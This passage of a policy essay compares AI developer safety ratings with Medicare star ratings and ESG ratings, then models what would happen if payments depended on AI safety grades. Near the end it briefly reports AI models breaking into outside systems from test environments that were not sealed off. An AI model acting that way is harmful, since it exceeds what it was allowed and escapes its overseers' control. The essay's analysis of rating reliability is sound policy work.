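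The cut points then kept rising. Winters and Tritt (2025) found in *Pointing the Way* that the 2026 cut points were the highest in the programme's history. They attribute this partly to real improvement by insurers and partly to two statistical rules. One rule limits how far a cut point can move in a year, so a large change in performance takes several years to be fully reflected. The other removes extreme results before CMS sets the cut points. This raises the cut points, because very bad results would otherwise pull them down.

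At Humana, the second-largest Medicare Advantage insurer, the share of members in plans with at least four stars fell from 94% in the 2024 ratings to 25% in the 2025 ratings. *Humana reports major decline in Medicare Advantage star ratings*, from Becker's, explains that a single contract covering nearly half of its members had dropped from 4.5 to 3.5 stars. *Humana soars, Alignment plummets in 2027 Medicare Advantage star ratings* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that the share rose from 41% to 93% in the 2027 ratings. The care that millions of people receive is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly. Large contracts and the four-star cutoff turned modest changes in measured performance into very large changes in the share.

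In 2024, two insurers, SCAN Health Plan and Anthem's plan in Georgia, also won lawsuits over the cut points (*5 recent payer lawsuits, settlements*, Becker's). The dispute was about the limit on how much cut points can change each year. CMS had just begun removing extreme results, so it recalculated the previous year's cut points without them and measured the change from those. The insurers argued that the regulation required CMS to start from the cut points it had actually published. CMS's method made statistical sense but didn't match the regulation's wording.

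### One phone call in French

CMS hires contractors to pose as customers and test whether insurers' call centres can help people who don't speak English. CMS recorded one French-speaking caller's test of a UnitedHealth call centre as a failure. According to UnitedHealth's account in Healthcare Dive, the centre connected the call within the required eight minutes, but the caller never asked the introductory question that CMS's guidelines require.

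One failed call rules out five stars on that measure. According to Healthcare Finance News, UnitedHealth complained that the resulting four stars lowered the overall ratings of several of its plans by half a star. If all 43 measures counted equally, losing one star on one of them would lower the average by only 0.023, so the plans that lost half a star must already have been very close to a rating boundary. In the AI Safety Index, a reviewer who changes one domain mark by a full letter moves a company's overall score by at least 0.023 points.

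In November 2024 a federal judge in Texas ordered CMS to recalculate UnitedHealthcare's 2025 star ratings without the disputed phone call, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare wins 2025 star ratings lawsuit requiring CMS to recalculate results*. CMS later dropped its appeal, according to HealthExec's *CMS drops lawsuit against UnitedHealth over Medicare Advantage star rating*. CSG Actuarial reported that another insurer, Centene, estimated that a phone call would cost it $73 million in revenue.

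CMS will remove the measure, along with others, from the 2028 ratings, according to Reed Smith's *CMS makes structural changes to Star Ratings system for Medicare Advantage*.

### Twenty contested measures

UnitedHealth won because CMS hadn't followed its own guidelines. In May 2026 the insurer Clover won a broader case, over whether CMS could use certain measures at all. Groom Law Group's *Oh My Stars* explains that the court rejected 20 measures as applied to Clover. The court held that the law didn't let CMS use the kind of data behind ten of them, and that CMS should have published the other ten and invited comments first, because they affected payments.

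CMS recalculated Clover's rating and raised it from 3.5 to 4.5 stars. Clover had asked for only four stars, which it said would have been worth about $120 million.

CMS then recalculated every contract's rating using only clinical quality records and two kinds of patient survey. Ratings stayed the same for 61% of contracts, rose for 9% and fell for 30%, according to *CMS appeals Clover's Medicare Advantage star ratings win*, from Becker's. This was in effect a large test of how much the stars depend on the choice of measures, and 39% of contracts changed rating under a narrower but still reasonable set.

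CMS applied only the increases. That was probably the easiest way to avoid more lawsuits, but it raised the average rating without any improvement in care. KFF estimates that it will add about $600 million to bonus spending in 2027. CMS has appealed the Clover ruling.

Despite the concession, CMS kept ten of the contested measures when it recalculated other insurers' ratings, and SCAN and Alignment Healthcare sued over them, Healthcare Dive reported. Centene sued over its 2027 ratings in October 2026, less than three weeks after they came out, according to *Centene sues the CMS over 2027 Medicare Advantage star ratings* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). By December, Healthcare Dive's *Tracking Medicare Advantage star ratings lawsuits* (2026) was following a "flood" of cases.

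### Do the stars track better care?

The evidence that the stars measure good care is weak. According to the Medicare Rights Center, MedPAC, the independent commission that advises Congress on Medicare, concluded in 2023 that it could not accurately describe the quality of care in different plans because quality reporting was too poor. KFF reports that the main criticisms from MedPAC and others are that the ratings use too many measures, don't account well enough for members' poverty and other social risks, and give the same score to every plan in a contract, even when the plans have different doctors and serve different people. AI ratings have a similar weakness, since they give one grade to a company whose models may behave very differently from one another.

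The most direct test, *Mortality Effects and Choice Across Private Health Insurance Plans* by Jason Abaluck and colleagues (2021), examined deaths among members after their Medicare Advantage plans closed. Members of plans with unusually high death rates tended to move to more typical plans, and fewer of them then died. This suggests that the plans themselves affected mortality and didn't just differ in how sick their members were. But the star ratings were uncorrelated with those effects. The data predate the bonuses, so the study doesn't test today's measures, but it shows that a rating can use large amounts of health data and still fail to identify the plans that keep people alive.

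Paying plans bonuses for higher star ratings doesn't seem to have improved care much either. *The Medicare Advantage Quality Bonus Program Has Not Improved Plan Quality* (Adam Markovitz and colleagues, 2021) compared Medicare Advantage members with people in commercial insurance. Some measures improved and others got worse, and overall quality didn't change significantly.

Insurers also found ways to raise their ratings without improving care. They could merge a low-rated contract into a high-rated one, and all the members would then count towards a bonus. Congress changed the rule in 2018 so that a merged contract starts with an average of the old ratings.

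Because star ratings help determine what Medicare pays insurers, choosing the measures is also a budget decision. In April 2026, CMS began simplifying the system by deciding to remove 11 measures, most of them administrative or too similar across insurers to be useful, and to add one on depression screening, according to CTeL's *Medicare Advantage (MA) Star Ratings*. It also kept an older reward for consistently high scores instead of introducing one focused on disadvantaged members. KFF reports that these changes will cost an extra $18.6 billion over ten years, partly because more plans will qualify for bonuses. On November 20, CMS proposed star rating reforms that would cut payments by more than $100 billion over a decade, according to *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

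### How much sustainability raters disagree

Many private firms sell ESG ratings, and they often disagree about the same company. The standard study, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon's *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six raters on 924 companies, using data from 2014. The average correlation between their scores was 0.54, and individual pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, by contrast, correlated at 0.92. An early draft of the study, which did not include MSCI, found an average correlation of 0.61 among the other five ESG raters, MIT Sloan reported in 2019.

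To find out why the ratings diverged, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and labour practices. They then estimated how each rater scored and weighted each category, which let them trace most of the divergence to measurement.

Credit raters agree partly because they all try to predict whether a borrower will repay, and they eventually find out. ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome, as Berg and colleagues point out, so nothing forces the raters to converge. AI safety raters have a similar problem, because catastrophes are too rare to check their grades against.

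Comparing AI raters' rank correlations of 0.70 to 1.00 with the 0.54 for sustainability raters makes the AI raters' agreement look stronger than it is. The AI correlations cover only five companies, and the gap between Anthropic and xAI is so wide that almost any method would find it. Many of the 924 companies in the sustainability sample have similar scores, so raters have far more chances to disagree.

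Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) find that ESG ratings still contain some useful information, especially in how scores relate to stock returns. They oppose requiring all raters to use one standard method, because that would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate.

### More disclosure, more disagreement

Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi (2022) found in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* that when companies disclosed more about their ESG record, raters disagreed more. This is evidence against the natural expectation that raters will agree more if companies publish more and leave them less to guess. The result held for the same companies over time and when new laws forced companies to disclose, which makes it less likely that it arose because controversial companies chose to publish more.

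The likely explanation is that when a company publishes little, raters have nothing to interpret and fall back on similar assumptions. Once it publishes detailed results, each rater has to decide what counts as good. Christensen and colleagues found that raters disagreed more about outcomes, such as a company's emissions, than about its policies.

The AI ratings show slight signs of the same pattern, with raters disagreeing more about companies that disclose more. Every rater puts xAI, which publishes little, last of the five companies they all cover. The raters disagree most about Google DeepMind, which publishes a lot of research. But Anthropic also publishes a lot and every rater puts it first, so the evidence for the pattern is weak. Still, new disclosure laws may not make AI raters agree. More disclosure could make the ratings better informed and also increase disagreement.

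### Loans priced by a score

In 2017 the Dutch company Philips agreed to a €1 billion credit facility with ING and other banks. The interest rate falls if Philips's rating from Sustainalytics, an ESG rater, improves, and rises if it worsens. Other companies have since taken out similar loans.

The rating usually changes the interest rate only slightly, often by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With a change of 0.05 points, a company that borrowed the full €1 billion would gain or lose €500,000 a year. The borrower and the banks also choose the rater, and they can name another in the next contract if they come to distrust it.

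A company that is free to choose its rater can use the one that scores it highest. If scores are normally distributed and those of six raters all correlate at 0.54, the company's score will be, on average, 0.86 standard deviations higher than if it had picked a rater at random. That is enough to lift a typical company to about the 80th percentile. With only two raters, the gain is 0.38, or 0.16 if their scores correlate at 0.92, as the credit ratings do. Loans like Philips's reward improvement, so the level of the score matters less than whether it rises, but a borrower still has reason to prefer a rater whose method is likely to favour its plans.

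Instead of using ratings, many banks now tie a loan's interest rate to specific targets, such as tonnes of carbon emitted, which an outside firm can verify. A target covers much less than a rating, but both sides know what the company has to do to get the lower rate.

### Regulating the raters

The main rules of the European Union's Regulation 2024/3005 on ESG raters apply from July 2, 2026. Raters that operate in the EU need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority or another recognised route into the market. They must publish information about their methods, handle complaints, and let a company point out factual errors before they first rate it. Regulators may not interfere with those methods, so two authorised raters can still reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

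The regulation also restricts conflicts of interest. For example, a rater can't offer consulting through the same legal entity. A similar rule for AI would have affected SaferAI, which helped write G42's safety framework and then ranked it third. The rule might not have affected the Future of Life Institute, whose possible conflict comes from its campaigns.

AI safety raters need no licence and have no official status. The table compares the three kinds of rating:

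| | Medicare stars | ESG ratings | AI safety ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rates | A government agency | Private firms | Mostly nonprofits and academics |
| Number rated | 508 contracts for 2027 | Thousands of companies | 9 on the AI Safety Index, 12 by SaferAI |
| Main evidence | Medical records, patient surveys, test calls | Company reports, questionnaires, news | Company documents, questionnaires, benchmarks, news |
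| Outside checks on the evidence | Auditors check clinical data | Some companies pay for checks on their reports | Very few |
| How to challenge a rating | Preview, administrative review, then court | Complaint to the rater | Varies, usually by contacting the rater |
| Legal standing | Federal law ties ratings to payments | EU rules govern raters, and some contracts use their scores | None |

### Audit and appeal

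Medicare insurers see their ratings before the public does. CMS runs two previews each year in which they can check their data. An insurer that thinks CMS has miscalculated its bonus can ask for a review and then a hearing. The review doesn't cover the choice of measures or the cut points, so insurers who object to those have to go to court, which is one reason there are so many lawsuits.

CMS also checks some of the data against other records, a step with no equivalent in the AI Safety Index. For the 2027 ratings, CMS used insurers' separate reports to check whether their data on members' appeals were complete, and lowered scores where it found problems.

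Among the ratings of AI developers, the Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closest to offering a proper appeal, because companies can contest their draft scores. SaferAI publishes its reasons, so a company at least knows what to contest. The Future of Life Institute accepts corrections, but a company can't see how individual reviewers graded it.

The AI Safety Index has no fixed weights within a domain, which would be a serious problem if a government used the grade to decide a payment. UnitedHealth won its case because a judge could compare the French phone call with CMS's written guidelines. A judge would have almost nothing to compare an Index grade with, so a US agency that relied on one might struggle to show that its decision was reasonable.

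Using private raters would also raise the issue of unlawful delegation of power. UnitedHealth argued that CMS had improperly let a contractor judge the phone call. Clover made a related argument about measures that outside organisations control, according to Georgetown Law's *Clover Insurance Company v. Department of Health and Human Services et al*, but the court in Georgia didn't rule on the delegation issue. An AI company could make a stronger version of this objection if a nonprofit decided the whole grade.

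Tying payments to a rating could also make its indicators harder to change. The Future of Life Institute added an indicator on military use between its last two editions without asking anyone's permission. If an American payment depended on the Index, the Clover ruling suggests that the government would have to invite comments before such a change. The law isn't settled, because a Texas court took a different view in Humana's case, which is also on appeal. But a slower process would be a problem for AI ratings, because their indicators need to keep up with new dangers.

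### Where the comparisons break down

CMS has data on millions of patients and can directly measure many of the things it cares about, but its star ratings haven't reliably identified the plans with the lowest mortality. AI raters know much less about what happens inside the companies they grade, so their grades probably deserve less confidence than Medicare's stars, though they wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way.

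CMS rates more than 500 contracts, so it can set cut points from the spread of results, and one insurer rarely has much effect on them. If raters set grade boundaries for nine AI developers in the same way, one company's improvement could push a competitor into a lower grade. Fixed boundaries, like those of the AI Safety Index, avoid that problem, though a stricter panel would still make each grade harder to earn.

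An investor who holds shares in 500 companies can also tolerate noisy ESG scores, because independent errors largely cancel out. The average error across the portfolio is only about 4% of the typical error for one company. Across nine AI developers, it would be 33%. Averaging would not help a developer that had to pay more because its own grade was wrong.

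## A payment tied to these ratings, worked through

No levy, rebate, insurance premium or public contract is known to depend on a published safety rating of an AI developer. Several proposals would tie money to something similar, such as a certificate or a research budget. The existing ratings' published scores are enough to work out who would have gained and lost if payments had depended on them.

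### What insurers, buyers and investors use now

Insurers that cover AI mostly do their own checks. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, Armilla draws on over 500 evaluations of AI systems, while Testudo relies on data about AI lawsuits, which are still scarce. A third firm, AIUC, certifies a system before insuring it. Its standard, AIUC-1, combines existing frameworks with auditable requirements for AI agents, according to Fortune (2025). Armilla and AIUC assess particular systems, so a single grade for the company that trained the underlying model would be of limited use to them.

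Insurers may want outside ratings more as the leading models become harder to examine. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re raised this problem after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) adds that unreliable evaluation methods make pricing even harder. The AI Safety Index wouldn't solve this problem, because its reviewers work mainly from public documents and survey answers.

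eWeek recommends that corporate buyers ask vendors for current test results, incident procedures and explanations of any changed safety commitments. It warns against reading the Index as a simple ranking of safe and unsafe vendors. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers risk scorecards for individual models, meant to support approval decisions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that compares how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

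Investors have less information to use. In *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes and colleagues (2026) write that there is no common set of indicators for distinguishing companies that manage AI risks well from those that "are merely making promises". Most investors can't easily avoid the industry either. In *What do investors believe about AI?*, Caldecott (2026) notes that seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta and SpaceXAI, make up about a fifth of the MSCI World share index.

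### Proposals that come close

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, proposed a 25% tax credit for investment in AI security research. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before and publish its findings. Axios (2025) reported that the group was asking Republicans in Congress to include the credit in a budget package. Officials would have to decide what counts as security research, but nobody would have to rate the company.

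*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) comes closer to tying a payment to a rating. It proposes a tax credit, perhaps 10%, for customers who buy AI services with a safety certificate. If customers spent $1 billion a year on a company's certified models, a 10% credit would be worth $100 million a year. Arbel also suggests priority in federal procurement for companies that lead on safety, and a public leaderboard that would bring them prestige.

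Other proposals give private verifiers a legal role. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. Such a certificate could be worth a lot of money to a company facing a large lawsuit.

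### $100 million per grade point

Suppose that a government pays each developer $100 million for every grade point on the AI Safety Index. It could use the numerical score, or it could use the value of the letter grade, which is 2.3 for a C+ and 2.0 for a C. The table shows how each company's payment would have changed between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026:

| Company | Old score | New score | Change if paid by score | Change if paid by letter |
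|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −$1 million | None |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −$3 million | −$30 million |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −$7 million | None |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +$22 million | +$30 million |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −$24 million | −$30 million |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −$11 million | None |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −$52 million | −$100 million |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −$55 million | −$100 million |

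OpenAI loses ten times as much under the letter system as under the numerical one. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much as OpenAI's, but its payment under the letter system stays the same.

Even the $3 million is large compared with penalties in AI law. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's Senate Bill 53 caps the financial penalty for a violation at $1 million. OpenAI would lose three times that because of a change that one reviewer could have caused.

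DeepSeek would have gained $65 million in Winter 2025 and lost $55 million of that seven months later. About $26 million of the gain would have come from two domains in which it had published nothing new. A company can't plan a safety budget around income like this, and the government would have little idea what it had paid for.

### The same companies under another rater

The government might prefer SaferAI's scores, but they are percentages, so it would first have to put both ratings on a common scale. One way is to compare each company with the average of the group and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread:

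Payment = $100 million × (company's score − average score) / standard deviation

A company above the average receives money and one below it pays, so the payments add up to zero. For the five companies that both raters cover, the Winter 2025 Index has an average of 1.866 and a standard deviation of 0.626. Google DeepMind scored 2.08:

$100 million × (2.08 − 1.866) / 0.626 = $34 million received

In Stelling and colleagues' December 2025 paper, the same five companies average 24.8%, with a standard deviation of 7.30 points. Google DeepMind scored 20%:

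$100 million × (20 − 24.8) / 7.30 = $66 million paid

| Company | Winter 2025 Index | SaferAI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +$128 million | +$126 million | −$2 million |
| OpenAI | +$71 million | +$112 million | +$41 million |
| Google DeepMind | +$34 million | −$66 million | −$100 million |
| Meta | −$122 million | −$52 million | +$70 million |
| xAI | −$111 million | −$120 million | −$9 million |

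Switching from the Index to SaferAI costs Google DeepMind $100 million, although both raters assessed the same version of its safety framework. The switch would make little difference to Anthropic and xAI. Google DeepMind would have good reason to lobby for the Index, and OpenAI and Meta for SaferAI.

Centring the scores also makes each company's payment depend on its rivals' scores. If OpenAI described a risk committee in its framework as fully as G42 does, its SaferAI score would rise by 1.4 points. With the average and standard deviation recalculated, OpenAI would receive about $10 million more, and Anthropic would receive about $9 million less without having changed anything.

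### The cheapest ways to gain marks

Companies already have a good idea of what earns credit. In Winter 2025, when the Future of Life Institute listed signs of progress for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it put answering its survey first for both. It advised Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to answer the survey too, and to sign or consider signing the EU Code of Practice. The introduction to the institute's *AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) invites companies to "showcase additional information" about their practices, which the reviewers consider when grading.

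The next table estimates what some of these steps would be worth at $100 million per grade point. The framework figure is based on the gain Meta made when it published its first framework. The other figures assume that reviewers weight the indicators within a domain equally and raise the company from an F to an A on one of them, so these figures are closer to maximums than to typical gains.

| Step | Estimated value | Would it reduce risk? |
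|---|---|---|
| Publish a first safety framework | $19 million | Somewhat, if the company follows it |
| Answer the survey | $7 million, plus any gains from better evidence | Only indirectly, by exposing weaknesses |
| Sign the EU Code of Practice | $7 million | A little, since the Act binds the company anyway |
| Endorse the superintelligence statement | $7 million | Not by itself |
| Run a human uplift trial | $11 million | Yes, if the results affect the release |
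| Cut test environments off from the internet | Nothing directly | Yes |

The trial is worth more than a signature, but it takes researchers, volunteers and time, whereas an executive can sign in a few minutes. Sealing off test environments would have prevented some of the break-ins of 2026, but a company that cared only about the payment would sign everything before it did that work.

Publishing a framework is the most useful of the cheap steps, because outsiders can hold the company to its promises. But California already requires large developers to publish one, so part of the payment would reward them for obeying the law.

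### Silence, pressure and closure

A company can also refuse to cooperate. xAI didn't return the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, and its lower mark for Information Sharing alone would have cost it between $15 million and $20 million. If the government treated missing answers as failures, it would in effect be fining companies for ignoring a private questionnaire. If it left them out of the calculation, companies would answer only when the truth helped them, and OpenAI's frank answer about late outside testing would have cost it money. A regulator with the power to demand answers could avoid this problem, but a nonprofit lacks that power.

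The payment would also put reviewers under much more pressure. When three to six reviewers grade a domain, one of them could move between $2.8 million and $5.6 million by changing their own grade for a company by a full letter. Under the letter system, the same change could move $30 million if the company were near a grade boundary. The seven reviewers are volunteers, and most are academics in a field where AI companies hire graduates, fund research and grant access to models, so a reviewer could feel pressure even if no company offered a bribe.

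Keeping the marks confidential protects reviewers from some of this pressure. But a company that lost $30 million would probably sue to see the marks, and the institute might then struggle to find volunteers.

The rater could also stop publishing. AI Lab Watch's last update was in September 2025, so a government that had tied payments to it would now be paying for conduct more than a year old. The government could switch to another rater, but the Google DeepMind example shows how much the switch could cost a company. The scheme would need to name a successor in advance and set an expiry date for scores that are not updated.

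### Which remedies work

Averaging several raters would reduce the largest errors. If the government averaged the payments calculated from the Winter 2025 Index and SaferAI's ratings, Google DeepMind would pay $16 million instead of $66 million. If it also included AI Lab Watch's July 2025 scores, Google DeepMind would receive $13 million. Less money depends on the choice of raters under averaging, but that choice still determines whether the company pays or gets paid. Averaging also doesn't correct mistakes that all the raters share.

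Broad bands would remove most of the noise. Suppose the government paid $100 million to any company that scored at least 1.5 on the Index and nothing to the rest. No company has crossed that line since Summer 2025, so neither OpenAI's lost C+ nor DeepSeek's swings would have changed a payment. Companies near the line would still be a problem. Meta scored 1.32 in Summer 2026 and had not reported to the G7 process, signed the EU Code or endorsed the superintelligence statement. If reviewers raised it from an F to an A on each of those three indicators, its score would reach 1.52, and it could collect the $100 million without changing a model.

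An error margin works better for small changes. Suppose payments changed only when a score moved by more than 0.28, the rough margin for trusting a gap between two companies. Six of the eight companies would have kept their Winter 2025 payments, and only xAI and DeepSeek would have lost money. DeepSeek's fall is the one least explained by its conduct, so the margin would still allow perhaps the most doubtful change. The government would also have to measure each change from the last score that altered a payment. Otherwise a company's score could fall by 0.2 in every edition without it ever losing money.

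Verifying the evidence would address a more basic weakness, which is that a company can earn money for a safeguard that exists only on paper. But somebody has to choose and pay the verifier. Weil argues that if developers do, verifiers will compete to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose money. For much the same reason, American car insurers fund an institute that rates the safety of cars. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors receive regular payments from the developer but can lose their own money if a defined disaster occurs.

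Those investors and insurers would have an incentive that no current rater has, but it would be weaker for the worst disasters. Weil concedes that premiums would hardly reflect a catastrophe too large for any insurer to pay for, and favors keeping public oversight for those risks. Insurers also may not look closely. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed the means of verification that would have let insurers get policyholders to reduce their risk, as well as price it.

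Fixed rules would make decisions easier to predict and defend, but they wouldn't remove judgment. SaferAI publishes its weights and checklists, yet a single 25-point step on its most heavily weighted criterion would still be worth about $13 million to Google DeepMind. With fixed rules, companies would also know exactly which sentences to add to raise their scores.

Appeals need fixed rules for reviewers, so that a company can show when a reviewer has broken one. They correct only grades that are too low, because no company appeals when its own grade is too high. If the total budget were fixed, rivals would have a reason to challenge grades that are too high, and the government would need to decide whether to let them.

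### Paying for one practice at a time

Most of these problems would shrink if the government paid for a specific practice instead of an overall grade. It could pay a fixed amount to any developer whose test environments pass an unannounced inspection, or to any developer that lets an outside team test a model before the developer's own staff use it widely and lets that team publish the results uncensored. The inspector would answer a much narrower question than whether a company deserves a C+ or a C, and a company that disagreed could point to the evidence.

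The research tax credit works in a similar way, but its condition, though simple, is hard to check because, as Arbel acknowledges, it is difficult to tell safety research from work that mainly makes models more capable. Arbel thinks large-scale cheating is unlikely because companies already have every incentive to invest in capabilities and would risk their reputations for a modest subsidy. Arbel may be right about elaborate fraud, but a company could in good faith relabel work it was going to do anyway. The requirement to spend more than the year before limits this, but it also means that a company that already spends a lot and continues at the same level gets nothing.

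A government could more easily repeat a test of the models themselves, and a company couldn't improve its result by signing a code. Artificial Analysis has an index that combines four public evaluations with one of its own, which checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. The index also counts answers to harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. But it deliberately starts with a narrow set of harms that nearly everyone condemns. Its tests wouldn't have detected the models that broke into outside systems, and developers could train their models to do well on the public evaluations.

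If the government pays companies for individual practices, such as secure test environments, they may neglect the practices left off its list. It can limit this by updating the list as new dangers appear, which is easier than renegotiating a formula for an entire grade.

### The case for using imperfect ratings

Refusing to use the ratings also has drawbacks. A government that pays every developer the same treats Anthropic and xAI as equally safe, which none of the raters believes. At $100 million per point, Anthropic would have received $201 million more than xAI in Summer 2026. By a rough estimate, chance differences between reviewers would typically change that gap by about $14 million. That error is much larger than the $1 million gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but small compared with the gap between companies two grade points apart.

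Insurers have also managed with poor data before. Weil notes that they covered satellite launches before there were past losses to base prices on, and cyberattacks while loss data were still accumulating. They charged more where they were unsure. If they did the same for AI, a secretive company would pay a higher premium, which it could lower by letting outsiders see more. Arbel adds that positive incentives are cheap and don't prevent stricter rules later.

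These arguments support small payments better than large ones. An insurer that sets a bad price loses its own money and can correct the price the next year, whereas a government that misjudges a developer's safety loses other people's money. The $14 million also accounts only for disagreement among reviewers. If the grades mostly reflect good documentation, the whole $201 million could go to the better-documented company, which may not be the safer one.

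The ratings are more useful where a mistake does little harm and somebody looks at further evidence before acting. None of the following uses depends on the difference between 2.31 and 2.28. A regulator could use the ratings to decide which developer to inspect first, and an error would mean one badly timed inspection. An insurer could ask harder questions of a company with an F for Risk Assessment and base the premium on the answers. A pension fund could use the low grades for Existential Safety to decide what to ask at a shareholders' meeting. For a public contract, a poor grade could trigger a closer review of the supplier, and the final decision would depend on the findings.
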